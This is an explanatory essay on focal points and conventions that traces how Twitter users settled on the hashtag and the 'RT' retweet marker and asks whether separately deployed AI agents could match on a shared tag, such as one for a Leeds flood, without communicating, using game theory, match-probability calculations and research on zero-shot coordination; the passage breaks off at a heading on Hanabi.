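# Hashtags as focal points, and whether AI agents could coordinate on shared conventions without communicating

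## Basic ideas of coordination, focal points and conventions

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and later writers have used it to explain parts of bargaining, language and money. A popular modern example is the hashtag, a word with a # sign in front, which Twitter's users adopted without any authority imposing it. Whether hashtags are a good example depends on what "without communicating" means, and so does the newer question of whether AI agents could settle on shared conventions in the same way. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as searching, writing and posting with little supervision. Different firms run these agents separately, often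 with no channel between them.

Suppose that a river floods part of Leeds. Two firms that have never been in touch each run an agent. One agent posts road closures, and the other posts the addresses of shelters. Residents search for posts by tag, so they find both sets only if the agents use the same tag. The shared tag could equally well be #LeedsFlood or #LeedsFloods.

### Why rational choice leaves the tag open

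The table shows the payoffs for each pair of choices, with agent A's first in each cell and agent B's second. A payoff of 1 means residents find both sets of posts, and 0 means they find only one.

| | B uses #LeedsFlood | B uses #LeedsFloods |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses #LeedsFlood** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses #LeedsFloods** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game because each party does best by making a choice that fits the other's, and more than one such combination is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses a table of the same form for two people who want to have dinner together and can choose between two restaurants.

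The standard tool for analysing such a game is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. If both agents use #LeedsFlood, either one's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it alone switched, so that cell is an equilibrium. The cell where both use #LeedsFloods is an equilibrium for the same reason. In the other two cells, either agent could gain by switching, so neither cell is an equilibrium. The analysis therefore rules out the mismatches but gives no reason to choose one match over the other, since both are equally good.

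There is also a third, worse equilibrium, in which both agents pick at random. If B picks each tag with probability one half, A gets an average of one half whatever it does, so A can't do better than picking at random too. The agents then match half the time, and less often when there are more options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 match, so players who choose at random win one time in a hundred.

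Thinking harder about the other party does not obviously help. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes two people trying to meet. Each wants to go wherever the other will go, so each tries to predict the other's choice, which depends on the same kind of prediction. Nothing in this reasoning favors one place over another. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to derive a single solution for games like this from rationality alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the restaurant case their theory has each diner choose at random. People plainly do better than that, so something besides rationality and the payoffs must be guiding them, either their psychology or their experience.

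Unequal payoffs can help people coordinate. In one version of Lewis's meeting problem, two people choose among three places, and both like the same one best. The better payoff might draw them there, but all three meetings are still equilibria, since neither person gains by going alone to the nicer place. Choosing between the Leeds tags lacks even this hint, because it is what game theorists call a pure coordination game, in which the parties care about matching but not about which option they match on.

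### Schelling's question about New York

In his best-known puzzle, Schelling asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City on a given day but couldn't agree beforehand on a time or place. Many chose noon at Grand Central Station.

In an interview with Steelman (2005), *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling explained where the question came from. While he was driving across the United States with two college friends, a police officer in San Antonio made him move the car, and he lost one of them for a while. The three realised that this could happen again in any city, so they spent an afternoon thinking separately about where they would go and compared notes that evening. All three had chosen the main post office. They had looked for a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could direct them to, and that public transport reached. Only the town hall,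 the main police station and the main post office fit. They chose the post office because each had left his mother a list of cities where he would look for mail, and travellers' mail went there.

The New York answer also had a local history. Schelling put the question to students at Yale in the 1950s, when most students in New England attended single-sex colleges. Couples met in New York, the trains ran to Grand Central, and the clock at its information desk was the natural place to wait. Schelling told Steelman that later students "almost never" gave that answer. The evidence is slight, coming from what the American Economic Association calls an informal survey, but Grand Central seems to have been focal because of the habits of a certain group of people at a certain time, not because of anything about New York itself.

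Salience is the degree to which an option stands out to a particular chooser for reasons other than its payoff. For an option to be a focal point, each chooser must also expect it to stand out to the others. Someone asked for any positive whole number might think first of a birthday, but if asked to match a stranger's choice, the same person has reason to look for a number the stranger would also think of. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for Schelling's Nobel prize, most people in this matching game choose 1, which is distinctive as the smallest number available. Theorists disagree about exactly what two choosers must have in common for such reasoning to work.

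Schelling did not believe that anyone could calculate focal points from the description of a game. He compared the attempt to proving by formal deduction that a joke is funny, and he thought that finding focal points would require experimental psychology. If he was right, the payoff table can't show which flood tag two programs would choose. #LeedsFlood is shorter and #LeedsFloods may be closer to how local people talk, but somebody would have to run the programs to find out which of these considerations affects their choice.

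### Lewis on conventions and precedent

Schelling's puzzles are one-off problems, whereas Lewis wanted to explain lasting regularities, above all the use of words, without assuming that anyone had explicitly agreed to them. *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but departs from it by arguing that a single person can have conventions too.

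Lewis's definition concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps coming up. Take the regularity to be tagging posts about a flood with the name of the town followed by "Flood". It is a convention if the following five things are true:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
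4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an alternative, such as the town followed by "Floods", that excludes the first regularity and that everyone would prefer to see followed if at least all but one were following it.

The five facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

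The fourth condition requires more than Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium I don't want to change my own choice, but in a convention I also want the last remaining person to conform. The fifth condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked too.

Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of Lewis's definition. The objections that matter most for AI agents concern how much it requires participants to know. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common-knowledge requirement, and Tyler Burge denies that participants need to know of any alternative. His example is an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language but still speak it by convention. On a looser definition that keeps the core of Lewis's idea, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to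 follow it, where another regularity would have served as well. If two programs both produce #LeedsFlood merely because the phrase is common in the text they learned from, their tags match, but neither program is following a convention even in this looser sense.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that a convention may begin when people arrive at one of several possible solutions by chance, by agreement or because it stands out. A solution that has worked once stands out more the next time. In this way precedent, meaning an earlier choice that later choosers can see and copy, builds salience until everyone expects everyone else to make the same choice.

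*The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012) discusses a passage in which Lewis himself noticed a weakness of precedent. No two situations are exactly alike, so following precedent means following an analogy, and there may be several. Suppose I telephoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you telephone me and the line goes dead again. I should dial if the precedent was that I call back, but wait if it was that the original caller does. The flood agents could have the same problem. Suppose both used #LeedsFlood last month, and now a named storm hits Hull. One agent might follow the pattern of place and hazard and write #HullStorm, while the other might again use whatever the local newspaper calls the event. Both would be following precedent, but residents would still miss half the posts. The economist Robert Sugden concludes from cases like this that learning from the past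 produces coordination only among parties who already extend past patterns in the same way.

### Measuring how well a group coordinates

Experimenters need a number for how often choosers match. The usual one is the coordination index, which Aharon and colleagues take from the experiments with people that Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, reported. Let n choosers each pick one of m options, and let m_j be the number who pick option j. Then

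CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all m options. This is the probability that two different choosers, drawn at random from the group, picked the same option. The first has picked option j with probability m_j/n, and of the n − 1 others, m_j − 1 picked it too.

Suppose ten agents choose among five tags, and six pick one tag, three pick another and one picks a third. The index is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 0.4. Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2.0. Random choice among m options produces a match about once in m tries, so it scores about 1 on the normalised index, and the ten agents match about twice as often as they would by chance. The maximum score is m, so 2.0 is perfect agreement when there are two options and a middling result when there are five.

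The index can also hide a split between groups. If five agents from one firm all use #LeedsFlood and five from another all use #LeedsFloods, the sum is 40 and the index rises to 0.44, even though no agent matches any agent from the other firm. For separately made agents, the relevant figure is the match rate across firms, which a pooled index does not show.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and then tune it, for example by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The model becomes an agent when the firm deploying it adds written instructions about its role and task and connects it to tools such as a search engine or a posting account. Two agents can differ at any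 of these stages. Aharon and colleagues mention differences in model, prompt, role and view of the task as reasons why agents that are each competent may still fail to converge.

A model usually draws its output at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same model with the same instructions can give different answers on different runs. If a model gives #LeedsFlood a probability of 0.7 and #LeedsFloods 0.3, two copies of it match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, slightly better than the 0.5 they would get by tossing coins. If both copies always took the more probable tag, they would match every time. If the model is paired with one that has the opposite probabilities, the match rate under random drawing falls to 0.42.

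### What the choosers can see

The difficulty of the flood problem depends heavily on what the agents can observe before they post. In an isolated choice, an agent receives no messages from the other parties and cannot see what they have done. Schelling's questions are isolated choices, and so is the flood problem if both agents must tag their first posts at the same moment. An isolated agent can still have relevant knowledge of the world. It may have learned from its training text how people tagged hundreds of earlier floods, much as Schelling's students knew where couples met.

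Repeated play is easier, because each agent sees what its partners chose in earlier rounds. An agent that used #LeedsFlood on Monday and finds that its partner used #LeedsFloods can switch on Tuesday, but if the partner switches too, they will miss each other again. Only the agents who took part know this history. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* reserves Lewis's word "recurrent" for a wider kind of repetition, across a whole population, where different individuals may meet each time. A habit formed by one pair then has to spread from encounter to encounter.

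A public trace is a visible record of others' choices, such as a feed of posts, that informs later choosers without being addressed to them. The agent that posts second can search for the flood, find the first agent's tag and copy it, without having to guess what the other agent finds obvious. Coordinating is still hard if several tags already have a following or the agents search different platforms, but the problem nearly disappears when posts arrive one after another in a single feed. Twitter's early users had such a feed, so the hashtag is good evidence of how people copy a visible precedent, but much weaker evidence of what they would have chosen in isolation.

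## How the hashtag became a standard on Twitter

In 2007 Twitter was a year-old service for posting messages of up to 140 characters. Anyone could look at a feed of every public post, but nothing linked posts on the same subject by people who didn't follow each other. Users fixed this with two conventions that are easy to confuse. They used # to mark a word as a topic, and they used a particular word for a particular event, as in #sandiegofire.

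### The symbol

Other services already used the # sign to group messages. Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system for live group conversation that dates from 1988, divided its conversations into channels. Salazar (2017) explains in *Hashtags 2.0* that a user typed "/join #XYZ" to enter the channel XYZ. Jaiku, a service for short posts like Twitter, had borrowed the practice. A Jaiku post that began with # and a name went to the channel of that name, which Jaiku created if it didn't exist yet.

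On 23 August 2007 Chris Messina, a technologist in San Francisco, asked on Twitter "how do you feel about using # (pound) for groups". His example was #barcamp, after a series of informal technology conferences. Two days later he published a blog post, *Groups for Twitter; or A Proposal for Twitter Tag Channels*, in which he named IRC and Jaiku as his models. Under his proposal, nobody would own a tag. The first person to use a tag would create it, and others could take it over once people stopped using it. Messina foresaw that if two BarCamps fell on the same day, the people involved would have to resolve the clash themselves, probably by moving one event to a longer tag such as #barcampblock.

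Some of his reasons for choosing # were practical. A Twitter employee had told him that it worked consistently on mobile phones, whereas the star key did not. A tag could also double as a word in the sentence, which saved characters. Because # had real advantages over some of its rivals, the choice was not a pure coordination game like the one between #LeedsFlood and #LeedsFloods.

The hashtag had rivals. People at the South by Southwest conference had started their posts with a plain "sxsw". People going to the Burning Man festival used a special account that gathered posts beginning with "burn". According to Messina, Twitter was considering a command, "g", that users would type before a group's name. Messina thought few people would remember a special command. Anyone could start using # without asking, but a Twitter employee had to set up the special accounts, as Messina pointed out.

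People discussed the idea in public. The writer Stowe Boyd endorsed it on the day of the blog post, in a tweet that Smithsonian magazine's *A Decade Ago, the Hashtag Reshaped the Internet* identifies as the first to use the word "hashtag". But one reader of Messina's post worried that Twitter would become a chat room, and another disliked having to repeat the tag in every message.

Twitter was even less receptive when Messina took the idea to its office, where staff were trying to repair a breakdown. In Twitter's *The hashtag at 10 years young* (2017), co-founder Biz Stone recalled cutting him off with a sarcastic "Sure, we'll get right on that." An extract in The Conversation from a book by Jean Burgess and Nancy Baym repeats a journalist's account in which Stone called hashtags "for nerds", while NPR (2017) quotes Stone as having told Messina to go ahead and do it. In all these accounts,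 Twitter neither adopted the symbol nor stood in its way. Messina told Euronews (2017) that he then started talking to people about it himself.

### The San Diego fires

Two months later, on 20 October, wildfires broke out across San Diego County. Nate Ritter, a local web developer and a friend of Messina's, began posting news of road closures and evacuations, eventually every two or three minutes. His posts had no consistent label at first, but he then began starting them with "San Diego Fires".

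Messina described what happened next in a post from that week, *Twitter hashtags for emergency coordination and disaster relief*. He worried that the phrase would be hard to follow because people might not keep its three words together. He looked at Flickr, a photo-sharing site that listed its most active tags, to see how people were labelling pictures of the fires. He picked "sandiegofire" from Flickr's tags as the one most likely to spread, and suggested it to Ritter at about four in the afternoon. Ritter began using it, as did two other people that Messina knew of, Dan Tentler and Lisa Brewster.

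In the same post, Messina regretted that he'd had no way to tell people which tag to follow, and he noted that a local broadcaster's posts would have been easier to find with the tag. Xconomy's *#Hashtag This* (2014) reports that other users, including San Diego news organisations, copied the tag. Starbird and Stamberger, who studied the use of Twitter in disasters, give mass emergencies a central role in the spread of hashtags, but their source for the San Diego episode is Messina's blog. The popular story that the fires made the hashtag popular therefore depends a good deal on the recollections of Messina, who proposed it.

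Not everyone who saw the tag understood it. One reader later commented on Messina's post that the tags in Ritter's updates had puzzled them, but searching for an explanation had seemed hopeless and it had seemed wrong to bother Ritter in the middle of a fire.

The # sign had no technical function at this point. Twitter had a "track" command that sent users every new post containing a chosen word, but it ignored the #, so tracking "sandiegofire" gave the same result with or without it. An outside website, Hashtags.org, began indexing tags in December 2007. According to Burgess and Baym, the most popular tags on its home page in April 2008 had tens of posts, or at most hundreds. Twitter turned all hashtags into links on 2 July 2009, according to DW's *#HappyBirthday! The hashtag turns 10* (2017). Readers could then click a tag to see other posts that used it. Messina told Xconomy that hashtags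 took off only in 2010, with the launch of the photo-sharing service Instagram.

The same kinds of influence helped both conventions, but in different forms:

| | # as a topic marker | #sandiegofire as the tag for the fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing analogy** | Channels on IRC and Jaiku | Tags on Flickr photographs of the fires |
| **Proposal** | Messina's public tweet and blog post | Messina's suggestion to Ritter |
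| **Visible use** | Posts by Messina and his friends, later Ritter's | Ritter's frequent updates, which others copied |
| **Urgent need** | Little before October 2007 | News of evacuations and closed roads |
| **Platform support** | None until July 2009, when use was already growing | "Track" found the word but ignored the # |

### Whether the agreement was unspoken

Unlike Schelling's travellers, who could not communicate with each other, Messina proposed the symbol in public, argued for it, answered objections and lobbied people one by one. He also suggested the event tag to the person whose posts mattered most. People did not independently settle on either the symbol or the event tag.

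Messina faced something like a Schelling puzzle when he went through Flickr's tags, trying to guess which one strangers would find natural. But unlike a player in such a puzzle, he could see what other people had already chosen, and he then told Ritter the answer.

The popular description is right that no authority imposed the hashtag. Twitter didn't require it, nobody could punish users for leaving it out, and a person who copied #sandiegofire from someone else's post had made no explicit agreement with anybody. Lewis's idea of precedent fits these later users well. They could see an example and had an obvious reason to follow it, since their posts would otherwise be harder to find.

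We can't tell from this story how much the visible example mattered compared with the qualities of the symbol itself. It would be easier to tell from a case where several conventions competed to do the same job and there was a record of who saw what.

### Seven ways to mark a retweet

A retweet reposts someone else's message with credit to the author. Twitter had no button for this until November 2009, so users made up competing markers, which they usually put before the author's name. *The Emergence of Conventions in Online Social Networks* (Kooti, Yang and colleagues, 2012) followed seven of these markers through a nearly complete record of Twitter up to September 2009, with 1.7 billion public posts, 52 million user profiles and 1.9 billion links between users and their followers. It counted anyone who had used a marker at least once as an adopter.

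| Marker | First use | Adopters | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| via | March 2007 | 751,547 | 5,367,304 |
| HT ("heard through" or "hat tip") | October 2007 | 8,346 | 22,657 |
| Retweet | November 2007 | 36,601 | 110,616 |
| Retweeting | January 2008 | 50,400 | 296,608 |
| RT | January 2008 | 1,836,852 | 53,221,529 |
| R/T | June 2008 | 5,300 | 28,658 |
| Recycling icon | September 2008 | 3,305 | 18,255 |

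RT overtook "via" even though it appeared ten months later, so being first was not decisive. Length probably mattered. The first post to use RT was exactly 140 characters long, which suggests its author shortened "Retweet" to make the message fit. The recycling icon came last even though one of Twitter's founders advocated it and another reposted the suggestion. Kooti and colleagues think it failed mostly because it was hard to reproduce, since users had to copy and paste it.

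Agreement was strong by the end of the record. Based on the shares in the table, two retweets drawn at random would carry the same marker about 82% of the time, for a normalised coordination index of about 5.7 out of a possible 7. Heavy users count many times over in these figures, and users could watch one another.

Kooti, Mason and colleagues (2012) examined individual choices in a second paper on the same record, *Predicting Emerging Social Conventions in Online Social Networks*. Nearly all adopters, 96.7%, had seen their marker in posts by people they followed before they first used it. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the researchers knew who followed whom only at the end of the period. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because only 2.5% of adopters had seen just one marker. Many people also used a different marker from the one they had seen most often. Among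 people who took up RT, 80% had seen it more often than any other marker, while for the remaining markers the figure was between 6% and 30%.

The date was the best single predictor of which marker someone chose. Up to October 2008, users abandoned the seven markers at similar rates and showed no sign of agreeing on one. By February 2009, RT had hundreds of thousands of uses, its competitors had thousands, and people who had been writing "Retweeting" or "Retweet" were switching. Kooti and colleagues conclude that people responded more to a marker's popularity across all of Twitter than among their own contacts. That is plausible, but the date is an indirect measure of popularity. Third-party applications for posting to Twitter had also adopted the markers, and a change in which markers they offered could produce the same pattern.

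A population can evidently settle on a convention even when its members' individual choices are hard to predict. A program that used the date, the number of times a person had seen each marker and facts about the person predicted the right marker 72.6% of the time, against a baseline of 70.4%. When the comparison was limited to adoptions on the same day, to remove the effect of the date, accuracy was 61%, where guessing would have given 50%. Yet RT came first in all ten of the countries with the most adopters, with a share ranging from 60% in France to 75% in Brazil.

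The early adopters of retweet markers had about a hundred times as many followers as ordinary users, but no single adopter was essential. Among the first thousand adopters of RT, the most critical individual was the only route by which 0.5% of the others could have seen the marker. Messina and Ritter look indispensable in accounts of the hashtag, but none of these studies traces the early spread of # in the same detail, so the story may focus on them because one of them wrote it down.

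### Rival tags for one event

Once everyone knows what # means, they still have to settle on the same tag for each new event. In *#Bigbirds Never Die*, Lin, Margolin and colleagues (2013) studied the four televised debates of the 2012 US presidential campaign, when candidates' unscripted remarks gave a huge audience something new to label at the same moment.

In the first debate Mitt Romney said that he would cut the subsidy to the public broadcaster PBS, and he mentioned Big Bird, a character in its children's programme *Sesame Street*. Posts with #bigbird and #bigbird2012 are both timestamped 21:28:12, and one with #savebigbird followed three seconds later. The three people had almost no time to copy one another, so their choices were about as close to independent as a public feed allows. All three picked Big Bird but differed over what to add to the name. Their common experience narrowed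 the options but did not lead them to a single hashtag, much as the Leeds agents might agree on the town and the hazard and still disagree about the final "s". Lin and colleagues selected these posts as examples, so the posts don't show how often people across the whole audience chose the same hashtag.

People kept adding new tags even though they could see the existing ones. About 15 minutes later, #supportbigbird became popular, largely because users reposted messages from a new account in Big Bird's name. Four of the debate's five leading new tags, measured over the following two days, came from Romney's remark about PBS.

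Lin and colleagues tracked about 2.5 million politically active users, who produced some 320,000 new tags during the debates. They kept the 256 debate-related tags that at least 100 people had used. These fell into "winners", which grew fast and lasted, and "also-rans", which did neither. Reposting sped up growth in both groups, while replies helped only the winners last longer.

The lack of a single winner is less surprising given that the tags served different purposes. #savebigbird is a political demand, while #bigbird2012 is a joke about a candidacy. Someone who wants to make the joke gains little by switching to the demand, so this was only partly a coordination game. People tweeting about a flood have a stronger reason to use the same tag. *Sharing News, Making Sense, Saying Thanks*, a study of the 2010 and 2011 floods in Queensland, Australia, found that Twitter activity there mostly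 used one tag, #qldfloods.

### Official tags for emergencies

If a common tag is so useful in a disaster, an authority could simply announce one. Moore and Verity (2014), in *Hashtag Standards for Emergencies*, proposed this in a discussion paper for the United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which published it without necessarily endorsing it. They wanted three kinds of tag:

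- a name for the disaster, such as #Sandy for the hurricane of 2012
- a tag for reporting damage and other non-urgent information, such as #PublicRep
- a tag for calling for help, made from the local emergency number and a two-letter country code, such as #911US

The tags include a country code because many countries share an emergency number. Britain, Ghana and Malaysia all use 999, for example. Moore and Verity cared less about the exact words than about keeping the tags short and publicising them before a disaster, as one would expect in a coordination game.

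Their main precedent came from the Philippines, where private users developed #RescuePH during floods in August 2012. The government then expanded the system, with separate tags for relief supplies and for the location of flooding. Luege, who taught a course on technology in disaster response, likewise says the government endorsed tags that were already in common use.

Meteorologists name a storm in advance, so an agency can publish a tag along with the name. Moore and Verity accepted that in other disasters the public would usually post first, and they advised agencies to watch which tag was becoming popular while encouraging a standard one. Even a named storm may have more than one obvious tag. The typhoon that struck the Philippines in November 2013 was Haiyan to international forecasters and Yolanda to Filipinos, and the paper writes about Haiyan but gives #YolandaPH as a model tag.

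An agreed tag could also become cluttered. As #RescuePH became known, celebrities promoted it, their fans reposted the messages, and real requests for rescue got lost among them. Other people filled the feed with advice on how to write a request. Moore and Verity therefore suggested putting instructions in pictures, which people could share without typing the monitored tags. OCHA's information officers tried the scheme in the 2014 Ebola epidemic by publishing #EbolaLR for Liberia, #EbolaSL for Sierra Leone and #EbolaGN for Guinea. The paper doesn't report how many people used these tags.

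Hashtags in general have similarly become less useful, although people still understand the convention. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Hashtag Became the Way to Instantly Invite Literally Everyone*, from the summer of 2026, describes marketers cramming dozens of tags into each post until readers learned to ignore them. In the 2020s, social networks also relied more on algorithms to sort their feeds, and tags attracted much less attention.

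### Proposals that failed

The hashtag is famous because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often such proposals succeed. Just before the hashtag, Messina proposed the "whisper" in *Whispering Tweets*. Users would type an exclamation mark before a message to show it only to a small circle of friends. He made both proposals in the same month to the same audience, and the name again came from IRC. One reader objected that existing conventions already served the purpose. The whisper never became a standard, and neither did most of the commands in the hashtag proposal, such as "leave #tag" for unsubscribing.

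The difference may be how much each idea needed from Twitter. A hashtag was readable as soon as somebody typed it, and it was somewhat useful even while Twitter ignored it. A whisper would have been visible to everyone until Twitter wrote software to hide it. The cashtag, a dollar sign before a company's stock symbol, fits this explanation. StockTwits, a community of traders, created and popularised it, and Twitter later made it clickable. According to MarTech's *‘Cashtag’ Ticker Symbols On Twitter Now Send Users To Search Results*, the dollar sign then joined @ and # as the only markers with an official function. Three successes and a few failures are too few to establish the explanation, though, and the recycling icon failed even though it needed nothing from Twitter.

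When Boyd later proposed a notation for locations called the GeoSlash, Messina wrote in *Stowe Boyd launches Microsyntax.org* that people could find out only by experiment whether it was the right syntax. The hashtag shows that a standard can spread without an authority when somebody proposes it openly and others can see it in use. To estimate how likely that is, researchers would need to count the forgotten proposals or rerun the same history many times. They can do such reruns with groups of interacting language models, but not with Twitter in 2007.

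## What theory says about matching without communication

Agents that choose in isolation can't copy each other the way Twitter's users could copy what they saw in the feed. If the agents match more often than chance, the cause must be something about the options or something they already share.

In the simplest case, the options give agents nothing to coordinate on. Suppose two agents must each press one of ten buttons that have no numbers, colours or order, and both follow a rule written beforehand to lead them to the same button. The rule can refer only to the buttons' features, which are identical. If it favoured one button, swapping that button with another would leave the problem unchanged but require the rule to give a different answer. A consistent rule must therefore give every button the same probability, so the two agents match one time in ten.

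Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Harsanyi and Selten's theory also requires that a solution not depend on arbitrary labels. This is why their two diners choose a restaurant at random.

Real options usually have features that distinguish them. #LeedsFlood is shorter than #LeedsFloods, for example, and one of them is probably more common in print. Under the symmetry argument, agents can use such a difference to match, but only if both can detect it and use it in the same way. Two people facing each other across a table can both follow the rule "take the cup on the left" and reach for different cups, because one person's left is the other's right.

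### Salience functions

Aharon and colleagues express this idea with a salience function, which scores each equilibrium of a game by how much it stands out to a player. The player's focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. In the flood problem, each equilibrium is a tag that both agents use, so the function scores the tags.

If both agents score tags with the same function and one tag scores highest, they both choose it. Their scores can differ as long as the same tag ranks first. If two tags tie for first, the agents also need to break the tie in the same way. Aharon and colleagues do this in their appendix by adding a small random number to each score, which makes another exact tie practically impossible. Both agents must add the same random numbers, because if each drew its own, they would match only half the time. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that this common draw is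 itself a form of coordination.

Two agents with different salience functions may have no shared focal point. If #LeedsFlood stands out far more to one agent and #LeedsFloods far more to the other, each has an obvious choice, and they choose different hashtags every time.

Agents whose functions differ can sometimes still match because of how the options are structured. Imagine five shelters in a row along a road, with nothing to show which end comes first. The two end shelters are interchangeable, and so are the two next to them, but the middle one is unique. Two agents who disagree about how striking the ends are can still meet in the middle if both look for the shelter that isn't interchangeable with another. Suppose instead that one of the end shelters is a church. Then no two shelters are interchangeable, so the agents must also agree on which one stands out most.

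A salience function describes a chooser's tendencies but doesn't explain them. It also doesn't explain why noticing an option would give a person a reason to choose it. Experiments with people address that question more directly.

### The probability of a match

Because language models usually draw their answers at random, a single favourite doesn't settle how often two of them match. Let agent A choose tag i with probability p_i and agent B choose it with probability q_i. Neither sees the other's choice, so the probability that both choose tag i is p_i × q_i. Adding up over all the tags gives

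P(match) = Σ p_i q_i.

Suppose that two models choose among three tags with these probabilities:

| | #LeedsFlood | #LeedsFloods | #FloodLeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Model B** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Two copies of model A match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Model A and model B match with probability 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.29, slightly below the 0.33 they would get if each picked a tag uniformly at random.

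Making the models less random makes the copies match more often and the mixed pair less often. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Halving it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises model A's probability for #LeedsFlood from 0.7 to about 0.91. Two copies of A then match 83% of the time, but A and B match only 13% of the time. If each model always picks its most probable hashtag, copies always match, and A and B never do.

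If A's developer knew B's probabilities, A could always write #LeedsFloods and match 70% of the time. But this reasoning leads to the circle that Lewis described. If B's developer has the same information about A and reasons the same way, B will always write #LeedsFlood, and the two will never match.

### What identical copies guarantee

The calculation suggests that everyone could match easily by running the same model. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Two copies with the same weights compute the same probabilities from the same text, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If both then choose the most probable tag, they match without reasoning about each other.

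Random sampling already weakens this guarantee, since two copies of model A match only 54% of the time. They would match every time if they sampled with the same random numbers, but someone would have to supply those numbers to both firms, just as someone has to supply the common draw that breaks a tie.

Different instructions make a match even less likely, because identical weights guarantee identical probabilities only when the input text is also identical. If one firm tells its agent to follow the wording of the local newspaper, that copy of model A may end up with model B's probabilities, which would lower the match rate to 29%. Updates can have a similar effect. If one firm moves to a new version a month before the other, the two firms use different models during that month, even though the brand name is the same.

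In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied these effects in a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can leave a light off or turn it on without losing points, but they have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and they finish with 5 points for certain. Either player can also quit for a small reward. If Bob has to guess what the light means, he is right half the time and the average score is zero, so strangers should remove the wall.

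Small changes in wording altered what the models did, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while the small model Qwen3-14B removed it less often. In a German translation, Qwen3-14B moved further towards quitting. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, which is from the same developer.

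The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could have used it to earn the full 10 points, but results got worse. In Alice's role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. This may be partly because Alice and Bob receive different texts. Identical weights don't ensure that a model would assume the same code as receiver that it would use as sender. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception in the ordinary version of the game, where it consistently took "on" to mean cat and so did well with itself and badly with other models.

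### The lever game and other-play

Researchers had already met the same difficulty in programs that learn games by trial and error. A common way to train such programs is self-play, in which one program plays all the parts and improves them together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how to train agents that can cooperate with partners they have never met, a problem they called zero-shot coordination. In their version, the designers of different agents may agree beforehand on a training method, but not on what the trained agents will do.

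In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, any of the nine better levers works perfectly, so the program settles on one of them by chance. A separately trained program also settles on one of the nine by chance, so the two match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Self-play never settles on the tenth lever, because a program playing with itself can always do better.

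Yet the tenth lever is the right choice for strangers. It is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, since the other nine are interchangeable, like the bare buttons. Two agents who both choose it earn 0.9, and it would remain the better choice at any payoff above one ninth of a point.

Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, finds this lever by modifying self-play. In every practice game, the program's partner is a copy of itself for which the levers have been randomly relabelled in a way that leaves the game unchanged. If the program pulls one of the nine equal levers, its partner pulls a random one of the nine, so they rarely match. The 0.9 lever can't be swapped with another because no other lever has the same payoff, so the program soon learns to pull it.

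In symbols, other-play looks for the pair of strategies π¹ and π² that maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the average score, φ is a random relabelling and E_φ is the average over all the permitted relabellings. The argument for this goal follows from symmetry. Without labels, a training method is just as likely to produce one relabelled version of a strategy as another. The average over relabellings is therefore the score that a designer should expect when the agent meets a stranger trained in the same way. In 30 training runs the other-play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and kept their score with new partners, while the self-play agents failed with them.

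By design, other-play does not use the shared meanings that Schelling's students relied on. Hu and colleagues note that people meet at Grand Central because the name means something to both of them, whereas their agents have no names to go by. The method also requires developers to agree on using it. If one developer uses other-play, the other's best response is to use it too, but the argument doesn't explain how two firms that never talk would both come to adopt it.

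### Results in Hanabi

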